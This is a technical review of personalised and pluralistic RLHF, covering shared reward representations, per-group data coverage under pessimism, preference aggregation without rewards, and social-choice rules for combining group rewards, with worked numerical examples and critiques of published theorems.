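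When the reward difference rises from 3 to 6, the rate of choosing the higher-reward option only increases from 95.3% to 99.75%, while the average response time falls by 45%. Response times are therefore most informative about strong preferences. With response times, the transformer's squared error goes to zero as the number of training examples, the number of comparisons from the newcomer and the number of people per comparison grow.

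The last of these requirements is hard to meet. The method averages choices and response times over many people of the same type who judge the same pairs, so the developer must already know which people share a type. With that many people, the developer could also estimate the reward difference from the log-odds of their choice rate, without using response times.

The experiments tested people like those in the training data and people with a different distribution of preferences. In the food experiment, 42 participants chose between pairs of foods, and the model saw 16 choices from the new group.

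| Model and data | Times used | Accuracy, familiar preferences | Accuracy, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, simulated | No | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Linear attention, simulated | Yes | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, simulated | No | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, simulated | Yes | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-2, food choices | No | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-2, food choices | Yes | 71.0% | 70.5% |

In the simulations, response times helped most with new preferences and slightly reduced accuracy on familiar ones. In the food experiment, the features were each participant's own ratings of the foods, so they already captured much of the difference between people. For chatbot responses, response time would also depend on the length of the text and how fast the person reads.

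### Why the annotators must be diverse

Zhong et al. and Park et al. both assume that the annotators' weight vectors h_i are spread fairly evenly over all s shared features. Formally, they require that the smallest eigenvalue of the s × s matrix formed by averaging h_i h_iᵀ over annotators not be much smaller than the others. If no annotator gives weight to a feature, the comparisons contain no information about it.

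The assumption is least plausible for features that only a small group cares about. Suppose that a share p of annotators gives the third feature a weight of 1 and everyone else gives it 0. The smallest eigenvalue is then at most p, whereas an even spread over three features would make it about 1/3 for weight vectors of length 1. Only the group's pNn comparisons help estimate the feature's d coefficients, so the common part of the group's squared error is about d/(pNn). In the numerical example, this gives the following values.

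| People who use the feature | Common part of their squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 |

One person with a unique concern gains nothing from sharing, since the error is 0.2 with or without it. For a group of ten, the common part is 33 times the personal part of 0.0006. The other annotators lose little if the fit gets the minority's feature wrong, because they give it no weight. A shared representation therefore helps least with rare preferences, unless the minority mostly cares about the same features as everyone else and only weights them differently.

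*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) makes a stronger claim about diversity. In its setting, users arrive one at a time and compare responses from the current policy, and the developer refits the rewards after each answer. Regret is the total reward lost by recommending the response with the highest fitted reward instead of the user's true favourite. If users' weights reveal every error in the shared features that would change someone's best response, regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds T there are. Otherwise, it grows at least as fast as log T. A positive smallest eigenvalue is enough to guarantee that the weights reveal these errors.

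However, the paper's other assumptions already imply the condition, so its lower bound never applies. The paper assumes that the class of candidate rewards is compact and that every user's best response beats all others by at least a margin Δ. If the condition failed, the class would contain pairs of rewards that were arbitrarily close on average but had different best responses. By compactness, some of these pairs would differ by less than Δ/2 on every response the reference policy can give. Given the margin, two rewards that close must have the same best response, which is a contradiction.

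This explains why Kang's theorem for fixed datasets needs no diversity condition. Under this theorem, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The margin is a strong assumption for language models, though, because a close paraphrase of the best response would be almost as good. Kang reports simulations with 10 to 100 users, but none with a population that lacks diversity.

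A developer can sometimes serve the annotators already in the data even if their preferences are not diverse. If they all have the same reward, their weights span one direction, and the problem reduces to RLHF with a single reward. Diversity matters when the developer wants to reuse the features for new people, whose rewards may depend on directions that the original annotators' weights do not span.

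### Sharing features between groups

Developers can apply the same idea to labelled groups, which is attractive when a minority group has few comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) learn one feature matrix from all the comparisons and a weight vector for each group. They then train a single policy for the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF does the same, but fits each group's reward separately.

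Their main lemma bounds the error of every group's reward by a multiple of √(d/total comparisons), even if the group contributed very few. This cannot be true in general, because other people's data cannot determine the weights of a group that contributed nothing. The proof, in the extended version *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), combines all the groups' errors but then treats the result as if it were one group's error over the whole dataset.

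The theorem that separate rewards are suboptimal also fails. Its lower bound on the advantage of sharing depends on a constant ξ, the smallest reward difference that any candidate reward guarantees on its most informative prompt. The paper assumes that ξ is positive, but the class of candidates includes the reward that is zero everywhere. This makes ξ zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any advantage.

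Another theorem gives the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy for the worst-off group. One part of this number grows like d/ε², as in ordinary RLHF. The other grows like 1/Δ⁴ up to logarithms, so halving Δ multiplies it by about 16. Here Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next in the entropy (the randomness) of each group's own best policy. The theorem relies on the faulty lemma and on the claim that the worst-off group always has the highest entropy. This claim can fail. For example, if one group gives two responses rewards of 2 and 0 and another gives them 5 and 6, the first group is worse off under any policy, but with λ = 1 and a uniform reference policy the second has the higher entropy.

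The experiments are more encouraging. In the first, the majority wanted short film reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. In the second, both groups gave some weight to correct answers to school maths problems, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred solutions that used guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the maths problems.

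| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing a representation helped when the minority was small, but separate rewards did better on the mathematics problems at minority shares of 15% and 20%. On these problems, the shared method's score also fell slightly as the minority grew, even though it had more minority data to learn from.

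The theory doesn't explain these gains. Each experiment had two groups, and the number of shared features was s = 2 for the reviews and s = 16 for the mathematics problems. Two or more shared features can reproduce any two weight vectors, so in the linear model the joint fit would give the same rewards as two separate fits. The improvement probably comes from how the networks were trained, for instance from training the same underlying language model on both groups' data.

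### When the shared features are only approximate

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, do not assume that a few shared features describe everyone exactly. Their method, P-ShareLoRA, starts from an existing reward network and adds a small correction to its parameters for each person. The correction is the product of a shared matrix with s columns and a personal matrix of size s × d₂, where d₂ is one dimension of the network's parameter matrix. The guarantee bounds a person's loss by a constant times

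√( log(A/δ)/(νNn) + (s·d₂ + log(N/δ))/n + (1/ν)·√(τ/N) + b_i ).

Here ν measures how strongly people's ideal corrections use the weakest of the s main directions, as the smallest eigenvalue did before. The term τ is the total squared size of everything outside those directions, and b_i is person i's part of it. The last two terms are a bias that more comparisons do not remove.

The bias can be concentrated in a minority. Suppose only 1% of people use a third direction, with weight 1, and the developer sets s = 2. Then b_i is 1 for those people and 0 for everyone else. The paper's guarantee for the average person has √(τ/N), which is 0.1 here, in place of b_i.

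The personal part can also be large. With d₂ = 4,096 and s = 8, each person has 32,768 parameters, so the bound is informative only for people with far more comparisons than that. Because the theorem contains a square root, the number of comparisons sufficient for a loss of ε should be proportional to 1/ε², not 1/ε as the paper states.

The paper also suggests that the shared part is easier to learn when users are similar, but its bound does not support this. If everyone's correction is the same vector (d₂ = 1) and s is at least 2, then ν is zero and the bound is infinite.

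In tests on the five most active workers in the Reddit TL;DR data, P-ShareLoRA correctly predicted 74.65% of choices with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. However, Kang cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones.

### Rewards predicted from annotator characteristics

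If the developer knows annotators' characteristics, such as age and education, they can predict a new annotator's reward without any comparisons from that person. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, write the reward as yᵀΘφ(x,a), where y contains an annotator's d_y known characteristics and Θ is a d_y × d matrix of rank s. In effect, the characteristics determine each annotator's weights on s shared features.

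Their algorithm estimates Θ by maximum likelihood, uses it to reduce both the characteristics and the response features to s dimensions, and applies pessimism in the smaller space. The loss is of order

√( ((d_y + d)·s + log(1/δ)) / total comparisons ).

With 20 characteristics, 1,000 features and s = 3, (d_y + d)·s is 3,060, compared with 20,000 for an unrestricted matrix. The bound depends on the total number of comparisons, so one comparison per annotator can be enough if there are many annotators.

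This method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same reward. If they disagree, it again fits one pooled reward for everyone who shares those characteristics. The annotators must also be varied enough to show how each characteristic affects preferences. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on college students' comparisons and then used by preschool children. Their method can adjust for a different mix of users, but only as far as the original comparisons show how preferences change with age.

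## Data coverage for every group in offline learning

When the dataset is fixed, a developer who is unsure how a group feels about a response cannot collect more comparisons from that group. With a single reward, pessimism is enough to handle this uncertainty as long as the data cover the best policy's responses. With several groups, the best policy is usually a compromise, and it may often give responses that some groups never judged. Each group's own comparisons therefore need to cover the policy that everyone will receive.

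### One coverage coefficient per group

Let v be the average feature vector of a policy's responses minus that of the reference policy's responses. Let G_u be the average outer product of the feature differences in group u's comparisons. Group u's coverage coefficient, C_u, is the length of G_u^(−1/2)v. All groups share v because they receive the same policy, but each has its own G_u.

Suppose the policy's responses are 1 point more technical than the reference's but otherwise the same, and two groups each supply 1,000 comparisons. The two responses being compared differ by 1 point in technicality in half of the first group's comparisons, but in only 1% of the second group's. The last column assumes that annotators are about equally likely to choose either response.

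| Comparisons used | Coverage coefficient | Standard error of the reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 1.4 | 0.09 |
| Second group | 10 | 0.63 |
| Both groups pooled | 2.0 | 0.09 |

The pooled coefficient looks good because the first group's data dominate it, even though only ten comparisons show the second group's views on technical answers.

### Pessimism with several rewards

Zhong and colleagues extend pessimism to N parties with a four-step algorithm. Each party is a person or a labelled group with its own linear reward and n comparisons.

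1. Fit all the rewards together by maximum likelihood, using a shared representation.
2. For each party, form a confidence set of all the weight vectors close to the fitted one. Distance is measured with G_u, so the set is wide in directions that the party's comparisons rarely vary.
3. For each policy, pick one reward from every set so that the resulting welfare is as low as possible. This is the policy's pessimistic welfare.
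4. Choose the policy with the highest pessimistic welfare.

Welfare can be the sum of the parties' rewards, their product (the Nash welfare function) or their minimum. Let e be the square root of the bound on each reward's squared error from the previous section, and let C be the largest coverage coefficient of any party. With high probability, Zhong and colleagues show, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best by at most order

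N · e · C.

The argument is the same as for one reward, except that every party's true reward must lie in its confidence set. Pessimism still competes with any policy the data cover well, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains for offline learning in general. But here the data must cover the policy well for every party, and poor data for a single party is enough to make C large.

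### Why the worst responses matter

The three welfare functions need different data coverage because comparisons don't reveal the level of a party's rewards. Adding 5 to all of one party's rewards adds 5 to the sum under every policy, so the policy that maximizes the sum stays the same. The data therefore need to cover only that policy when the goal is to maximize the sum.

The product and the minimum do change, so they need a zero for each party. Zhong and colleagues use the party's worst response to the prompt and count the party's gain above it. An unseen response can then decide the choice between two responses that everyone has compared many times. Take one prompt, two groups and these rewards:

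| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | unknown |

Both groups have unlimited comparisons of a with b, but group 2 never judged c, so its reward for c could be anything from −3 to 3.

| Group 2's reward for c | Sum, a and b | Product of gains, a and b | Smaller gain, a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 3 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| −3 | 3 and 2 | 9 and 4 | 3 and 1 |

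The sum favours a over b in either case. If group 2 dislikes c less than a, then a is its worst response, its gain from a is zero, and both the product and the minimum favour b. If group 2 dislikes c much more than a, its gain from a is large enough for a to win under both rules. Pessimism assumes the first case, which is less favourable for both a and b, and therefore picks b.

For these two rules, the coefficient of Zhong and colleagues covers three things: the best policy, each party's true worst response, and the response that looks worst under the pessimistic reward. The third is unnecessary. Bounding the loss from one side only, we need each party's data to cover a single vector, the difference in features between the best policy's response and that party's true worst one. (With several prompts, one has to compute this length for each prompt and then average. The published proof averages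 the vectors first, which lets errors on different prompts cancel when they shouldn't.)

Even so, the requirement is hard to meet for language models. The worst possible response to a prompt is presumably gibberish or abuse, and few datasets include every group's judgment of it. The developer can restrict the problem to a short list of candidate responses. Zhong and colleagues also mention using each group's reward under a reference policy as the zero point. That is easier to cover, because the compared responses often come from the reference policy. But some gains can then be negative, and the product of two negative gains is positive, so the developer must exclude policies that leave any group below the reference.

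### When a group never judged another group's favourite

Now suppose the data gap concerns a response the developer might actually deploy. Group 1 loves response a, but group 2 has never compared it with any other response.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | unknown, from −3 to 3 | 1 | 0 |

With the sum as the objective, the pessimistic total is 3 − 3 = 0 for a and 2 for b, so the pessimistic choice is b. A developer who replaced group 2's missing reward for a with a neutral 0 would have picked a, with an estimated total of 3. The pessimistic choice is also b under the product and the minimum, because a might be group 2's worst response.

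Group 2's silence thus works like a veto on group 1's favourite. Whether this is desirable depends on what group 2 really thinks.

| Group 2's true reward for a | Total for a | Total for b | Loss of the pessimistic choice | Loss of the neutral choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The largest possible loss is greater under pessimism, at 4 rather than 2. Pessimism guarantees a total of at least 2, and it has no loss when both groups have judged the best response. If a is best, group 2's coverage coefficient for a is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

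The developer should prefer a whenever group 2's reward for it is above −1, and checking this would take very little data. At a reward of −1, group 2 would choose a over c 27% of the time. If group 2 is actually indifferent between a and c, about 19 comparisons of the two would put its choice rate two standard errors above 27%.

This example gives each response its own reward. With shared features, group 2's comparisons could be informative about a even if none of them included a, provided they varied the features in which a differs from c.

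### Does the loss grow with the number of parties?

The factor N makes the bound large. In the previous section's numerical example, with 1,000 people, e was about 0.12, so the bound is about 120C before any constants. By comparison, nobody can lose more than 2 if reward gaps never exceed 2. How much of the factor N reflects possible loss, rather than a loose bound, depends on the welfare function.

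For the sum, most of it arises because a sum over 1,000 people is 1,000 times their average. Dividing by N gives a loss in average reward of at most e times the average of the C_u. A group that makes up 1% of the population then contributes only 1% of its own error to the average.

Even this may be too cautious, because the algorithm lets every party's reward take its least favourable value at the same time, whereas independent estimation errors partly cancel when summed. If the parties' fits were independent and nearly unbiased, the error of the sum would grow like √N. A single confidence set for the sum could take advantage of this cancellation, as long as each party has enough comparisons to make the bias in its own fit negligible.

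For the minimum, the factor of N seems to be an artefact of the proof. If several numbers each change by at most some amount, the smallest changes by at most that amount too. The loss is therefore at most of order e·C, determined by the largest error of any party. Zhong and colleagues reach this maximum over parties but then replace it with the sum, which introduces the factor of N. Without that step, the bound depends on N only through the log N inside e, which comes from requiring all N confidence sets to hold at once.

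If each of N gains is 1% too low, their product is about N% too low, so a factor of N is natural for the product's relative error. The geometric mean of the gains is still only 1% too low. But the published bound also hides a factor that depends on N, the largest possible gain raised to the power N−1, which is 512 for ten parties with gains of up to 2.

Zhong and colleagues also give a lower bound for the product. For s above 6 and enough comparisons, it states that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times

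C · N · √(s/n).

The upper bound exceeds this by a factor of at least √s, the same gap as for personal rewards. Zhong and colleagues relate this gap to an open problem in statistical estimation.

The lower-bound construction takes a hard single-annotator problem from Zhu and colleagues, in which any method loses some amount Δ of reward, and gives N parties identical copies of it. If R is the best achievable gain for each party, the product of the parties' gains falls from R^N to (R − Δ)^N, a drop of roughly N·R^(N−1)·Δ.

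This argument has two problems. First, the proof treats R^(N−1) as a constant, although R in the construction is close to 1/s when n is large. With s = 9 and five parties, R^(N−1) is about 1/6,600. Second, the parties all have the same reward, so a learner can pool their Nn comparisons and reduce Δ by a factor of √N. The construction then supports only a factor of √N, not N. So it remains unproved that the loss must grow in proportion to the number of parties, though learning many rewards from separate data surely increases the loss somewhat.

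### A guaranteed floor for one group

A developer can maximise the majority's reward subject to a floor on the minority's, instead of including the minority in a welfare function. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for this problem with a KL penalty of weight λ. If r₁ is the majority's reward and r₂ the minority's, the best policy for a given multiplier μ on the floor constraint is the usual reweighting of the reference policy by exp((r₁ + μr₂)/λ), so only μ remains to be found.

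The cautious version of their algorithm raises the floor by ε₂, the largest error that the confidence set allows in the protected group's reward, and then searches for μ by repeated halving. With high probability, the resulting policy respects the original floor. If the algorithm can't certify that any policy meets the raised floor, it stops and reports this. The loss in the penalised objective, compared with the best policy that meets the floor, is at most

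min(2ε₁, ε₁²/(2λ)) + 2Rε₂,

plus a search error that halves at every step. Here ε₁ is the corresponding error in the majority's reward and R is an upper limit on μ that the developer can compute.

The majority's error enters quadratically because, under a KL penalty, small reward errors shift the policy only slightly away from its optimum. The protected group's error enters linearly because raising a floor lowers the achievable objective in direct proportion. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and R = 2, the majority's error contributes 0.05 and the protected group's contributes 0.40. When the floor binds, additional comparisons are therefore probably more useful if they come from the protected group, which rarely has the most data.

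Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of r₂, so an absolute floor such as "at least 0.5" is meaningless until someone fixes that level. Latham and Moharrami point out that a floor on the improvement over the reference policy avoids this problem, though it is a different requirement.

The paper's language-model experiment does not test the guarantee. It uses about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, so the two "groups" are criteria rather than people. The trained policy came within 0.001 of its helpfulness floor on the training data, but this was measured with the same fitted reward used to train it. The fitted weight vector had a length of about 116, so with features of length 1 the theory must allow reward gaps of up to 232, which makes the factor 1/γ in the bound exceed 10^100.

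### Preferences without rewards

A group's choices may not fit any reward function, for instance because they contain cycles. Zhong and colleagues cover this case with a pessimistic version of the von Neumann winner, the randomised policy that no other policy beats on average. Nash learning from human feedback selects the von Neumann winner when there is no KL limit.

For each prompt and each pair of responses, the developer computes every party's margin, (wins − losses)/comparisons, and averages it over the parties. A pair that a party never compared counts as a tie. From each average margin the developer subtracts an allowance for uncertainty,

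√(2 log(4NXm²/δ) / smallest number of comparisons any party made of that pair),

where X is the number of prompts and m the number of candidate responses. The learned policy is the one with the best worst-case margin in this reduced table. (The allowance for comparing a response with itself should be zero, because that margin is known. The published formula makes it large.)

With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy beats the learned one by more than

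8m · log(4NXm²/δ) · √(C/n).

The coefficient C in this bound is the largest ratio between how often a pair of responses would come up if the winner played against some opponent and how often that pair occurs in the data. This measure is stricter than the previous one because it requires every party's data to include direct comparisons of the winner's responses with every alternative.

The bound is loose. A margin can't exceed 1, but the formula gives 6.2 for two groups, one prompt, four responses, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons per group, spread evenly over the six pairs. Using the allowances directly gives a much tighter bound of 0.19, because each allowance is about 0.10 and the proof shows that the worst-case margin is at most twice that.

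Zhong and colleagues add a modest efficiency guarantee. If every party's preferences are consistent enough and there is enough data, a response that everyone likes less than some other response gets little probability. Without that consistency, the guarantee can fail. For example, if everyone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the von Neumann winner chooses b with probability one third, even though everyone prefers a to b.

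### Covering the winner is not enough

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can succeed with data that cover only the winner's responses, whereas pessimism can when there is a single reward. Their example has one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. The data come from a policy that gives a and b a quarter of the time each, gives c half the time and never gives d. In any comparison among a, b and c, each response wins with probability 1/2. The proof considers two possible worlds, which differ only in how d compares with the other responses.

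| | d against a | d against b | d against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | tie | d always wins | c always wins |
| World 2 | d always wins | tie | d always wins |

Always answering a is a von Neumann winner in world 1, because a ties with every response there, and always answering b is one in world 2 for the same reason. The data cover both a and b well, but they look the same in both worlds no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. Always answering a loses every comparison with d in world 2, and always answering b loses every comparison with d in world 1.

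The best hedge answers b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each. In either world, some opponent still beats it 62.5% to 37.5%, a margin of 1/4, and no policy does better in both worlds.

With general preferences, a policy is judged by its result against its strongest opponent, which may be a response with no data. A single reward avoids this problem because a response's value doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. The same problem can arise in a mixed population even if each group follows a Bradley–Terry model, since the averaged preferences may not follow any single reward.

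Huang and colleagues also prove that their algorithm succeeds if, for every policy, the data cover an opponent that is nearly the strongest against it. This condition requires more than covering the winner but less than covering everything. Here d is the strongest opponent of many policies, and the data contain nothing on it.

### Penalties in place of confidence sets

Confidence sets are hard to construct for a large neural network. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues instead uses a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which grows faster than KL as the policy moves away from the data. For example, if a policy always gives a response that has probability 1/1,000 under the reference policy, its KL divergence is only 6.9. But its squared reward error can be 1,000 times the average on the data, because the response makes up so little of the data. The χ²-based penalty grows in line with this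 ratio.

For a single reward, the new method, χPO, makes a small change to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), replacing log(π/π_ref) with log(π/π_ref) + π/π_ref. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, using a model with about one billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to a baseline.

| λ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
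|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings (first row), the difference is within the noise. χPO degrades much less when training goes on too long or λ is too small, partly because the same λ gives it a stronger penalty.

The penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the compared responses, so in a mixed population it protects a group only if that group judged responses from the same policy. If a minority's comparisons come from an older model, the ratio to the current reference policy does not show what the minority's data cover.

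The ordinary KL penalty can also be enough, if it counts as part of the objective. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies general preferences when both players in the game pay a KL penalty. It reports that a policy fitted without pessimism comes within ε of the optimum using a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, with data that need to cover only a single policy. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the penalty again keeps every candidate for the optimal policy within a factor of e^(1/λ) of the reference policy. In the four-response example, neither player may use d. This restriction doesn't help people who would have preferred d, and the e^(1/λ) limit is very loose when λ is small.

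### Checks on each group's data

A developer can run most of the following checks before collecting any new labels.

1. **Compute C_u for the trained policy, group by group.** This takes only the features of the compared responses and of the policy's responses. If a group has fewer comparisons than features, G_u has no inverse, and the developer should check whether v lies in the space that the group's feature differences span. If it doesn't, the group's data put no limit on how much it may dislike the policy. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to G_u makes the calculation possible but can hide this, so the multiple should shrink as data accumulate.

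2. **Use the policy's own direction.** A simpler bound uses the smallest eigenvalue of G_u, which covers all policies at once. Latham and Moharrami note that for features of length 1 and independently drawn responses, that eigenvalue is at most about 2/d. With 4,096 features, the coefficient for the worst direction is then at least 45, even for excellent data.

3. **Put a lower limit on each group's improvement over the reference policy.** The constants in the theorems are too loose for this. Refitting the reward on resampled annotators gives a more realistic range, but only in directions that the group's data vary. Where there are no data at all, every refit may return the same default value, and the range looks reassuringly narrow.

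4. **Count comparisons of the responses that the policy gives most often.** For a policy trained on preferences without rewards, the count should cover pairs: the policy's usual response against each serious alternative, in every group. For the product or the minimum, it should also include the response that serves as each group's zero.

5. **Choose the policy twice, with fitted and with pessimistic rewards.** Where the two choices agree, better coverage is unlikely to change the decision. Where they differ, the disagreement identifies the group and the response to ask about, and a few dozen comparisons may be enough.

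The reward model can be wrong even with good coverage. If the true reward isn't linear in the features, the error can persist however small C_u is, so each group should also judge a sample of the trained policy's own responses. The coverage check needs repeating after every round of training because v changes with the policy.

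## Choosing how to combine the rewards

A developer who has learned a reward for each group but can release only one policy needs a rule for combining the rewards. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting one pooled reward also settles the trade-offs between people, but by a hidden rule. With separate rewards, the developer can choose the rule openly. Most rules, however, depend on facts about the rewards that the developer can't learn from comparisons.

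### Sum, product and minimum

For the two equally large groups in this example, the sum, the product and the minimum of their utilities each choose a different response.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 1 | **7** | 6 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 2 | 6 | **8** | 2 |
| c | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.25 | **2.5** |

Moving from a to b lowers group 1's utility by more than it raises group 2's, so the sum falls. But it doubles group 2's utility and cuts group 1's by only a third, so the product rises. Group 1's losses don't affect the minimum until group 1 is the worse-off group. Randomising between responses would not improve on any of the three choices.

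### Six axioms

Park and colleagues list six axioms from social choice theory that a rule for comparing outcomes might satisfy:

- Monotonicity: an outcome improves if one person's reward rises and nobody's falls.
- Symmetry: it doesn't matter who receives which reward.
- Continuity: small changes in rewards don't cause abrupt changes in the ranking.
- Independence of unconcerned people: if someone gets the same reward from two outcomes, the size of that reward doesn't affect which outcome ranks higher.
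- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them and leaves the total unchanged.
- Scale independence: multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

For positive rewards, these axioms lead to a family of rules with one parameter, α. The rules rank outcomes by

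(1/α) · Σ_u w_u · r_u^α, or by Σ_u w_u · log r_u when α = 0.

This gives the sum at α = 1, the product at α = 0 and the minimum in the limit as α goes to −∞. Park and colleagues allow any α, but values above 1 violate the Pigou–Dalton principle. At α = 2, for example, rewards of 1 and 3 score higher than 2 and 2. The sum satisfies only a weak version of the principle, because transfers don't change it. The minimum violates monotonicity, because it doesn't rise when only people who aren't worst off gain.

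Park and colleagues themselves replace scale independence with translation independence, under which adding a constant to everyone's rewards doesn't change the ranking. The rules are then

(1/α) · log Σ_u w_u · exp(α·r_u),

with the average reward at α = 0 and again the minimum as α goes to −∞. The product is not in this family. In the example, the rule chooses a at α = 0, b at α = −1 and c at α = −2.

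The constant in the axiom has to be the same for everyone. Park and colleagues print the axiom with a separate constant for each person, but only the average reward satisfies that stricter version.

### What comparisons leave open

Separate constants for each group matter because comparisons don't determine the level of a group's reward, and they determine its scale only if we assume a value for β. All three rows below are therefore consistent with the same data, provided that group 2's β is 0.2 instead of 1 in the last row.

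| Change to group 2's rewards | Sum chooses | Product chooses | Minimum chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a | b | c |
| Add 5 | a | a | a |
| Multiply by 5 | c | b | a |

Adding a constant to each group's rewards doesn't change which option has the highest sum, but the sum requires the groups' rewards to be on a common scale. The product requires a zero point for each group but not a common scale. The minimum requires both a common scale and zero points. Multiplying group 2's rewards by 5 makes the sum pick the option that the minimum picked before, and the minimum pick the one that the sum picked.

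### Only weighted sums ignore the constants

Proposition 3.1 of Shirali and colleagues generalises the point about constants. Let f be a rule that takes the types' rewards for one response and returns a single number. If f ranks the responses in the same order for every set of rewards consistent with the data, then under mild conditions f must be affine:

f(r) = a₀ + Σ_u a_u · r_u.

This excludes both the product and the minimum.

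The proof is easiest to follow with a KL penalty. Let r and r′ be the lists of the types' rewards for two responses, and let c contain one constant per type. Adding c to both lists changes nobody's choices, so it should not change the trained policy. That policy depends on differences in f, so f(r + c) − f(r′ + c) must be the same for every c. Setting c = −r′ gives

f(r) − f(r′) = f(r − r′) − f(0).

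The function f(r) − f(0) is therefore additive, so it is linear if it is continuous or monotone. As the proposition is worded, only the order of the responses has to stay the same, so increasing functions of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, also qualify.

The proposition doesn't determine the weights a_u. Shirali and colleagues recommend the population shares, because any other weights would count some people more than others. The proof also assumes the scale of each reward is known. If the scales were unknown too, the only weighted sums with a stable ranking would be those that put all the weight on one type. So the case for the average reward depends on the assumption that β is the same for everyone.

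### Choosing a zero

Zhong, Gao and colleagues' revised paper on multi-party RLHF, *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), uses a new example to argue for combining rewards by their product or minimum. Half of the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. The product and the minimum both favour B, the compromise. Pooling and the sum don't, because annotators split evenly on every pair and the rewards sum to 1 for every response.

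This holds if the developer combines the rewards response by response. If the developer first averages each group's reward over the policy's responses, a policy that outputs A or C with equal probability gives each group an average reward of 1/2, which is as good as B.

For the product and the minimum, each group's zero can be its reward for its worst response or its average reward under the reference policy. Park and colleagues note that the product can satisfy translation independence when the worst response sets the zero. This is consistent with Proposition 3.1, which covers only rules that score a response without using the rewards of other responses.

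The next table applies these options to the first example, assuming that the policy always gives the same response. For the product rule, the table excludes any response that would leave a group below its zero. Response d is a new candidate, worth 3 to group 1 and −1 to group 2.

| Zero for each group | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | a | b | c |
| Worst of a, b and c | a | b | b |
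| Worst of a, b, c and d | a | a | a |
| Reference policy always gives a | a | a | a |
| Reference policy always gives b | a | b | b |
| Reference policy always gives c | a | c | c |

Adding d makes the product and minimum rules select a instead of b, even though no rule selects d itself. Of the original three responses, a is the one group 2 likes least. Group 2's dislike of d lowers the zero point from which its gains are measured, so its gain from a becomes large. A developer who uses this zero point needs to be able to justify the list of candidates.

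Using the reference policy as the zero favors the status quo. If the reference policy gives a, b or c, the product and the minimum both keep that answer, because each of the three is efficient and replacing it always makes one group worse off. Real reference policies also give some answers that nobody wants, so some changes to them can benefit everyone.

### Max-min training

Chakraborty and colleagues chose the minimum for MaxMin-RLHF. Training proceeds as follows:

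1. Sort the annotators into K types and fit a reward to each, using the hard-assignment procedure described earlier.
2. Estimate J_u, the average reward minus the KL penalty, for each type under the current policy.
3. Find the type with the lowest J_u.
4. Update the policy with one step of PPO on that type's reward, including the KL penalty.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

When the policy has improved enough for one type, another becomes the worst off and determines the next update. The types' shares of the population don't affect the updates. If the developer could adjust every response's probability directly, this would be a standard subgradient method, which approaches the best worst-case value when the step sizes shrink appropriately. This convergence guarantee doesn't apply to a neural network trained with PPO.

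Step 3 compares the levels of separately fitted rewards, but those levels are arbitrary. Adding 10 to one type's reward would not change how well it fits the data, but the algorithm would then hardly ever select that type. The published algorithm doesn't set a common zero for the rewards, so a developer should add a step that does.

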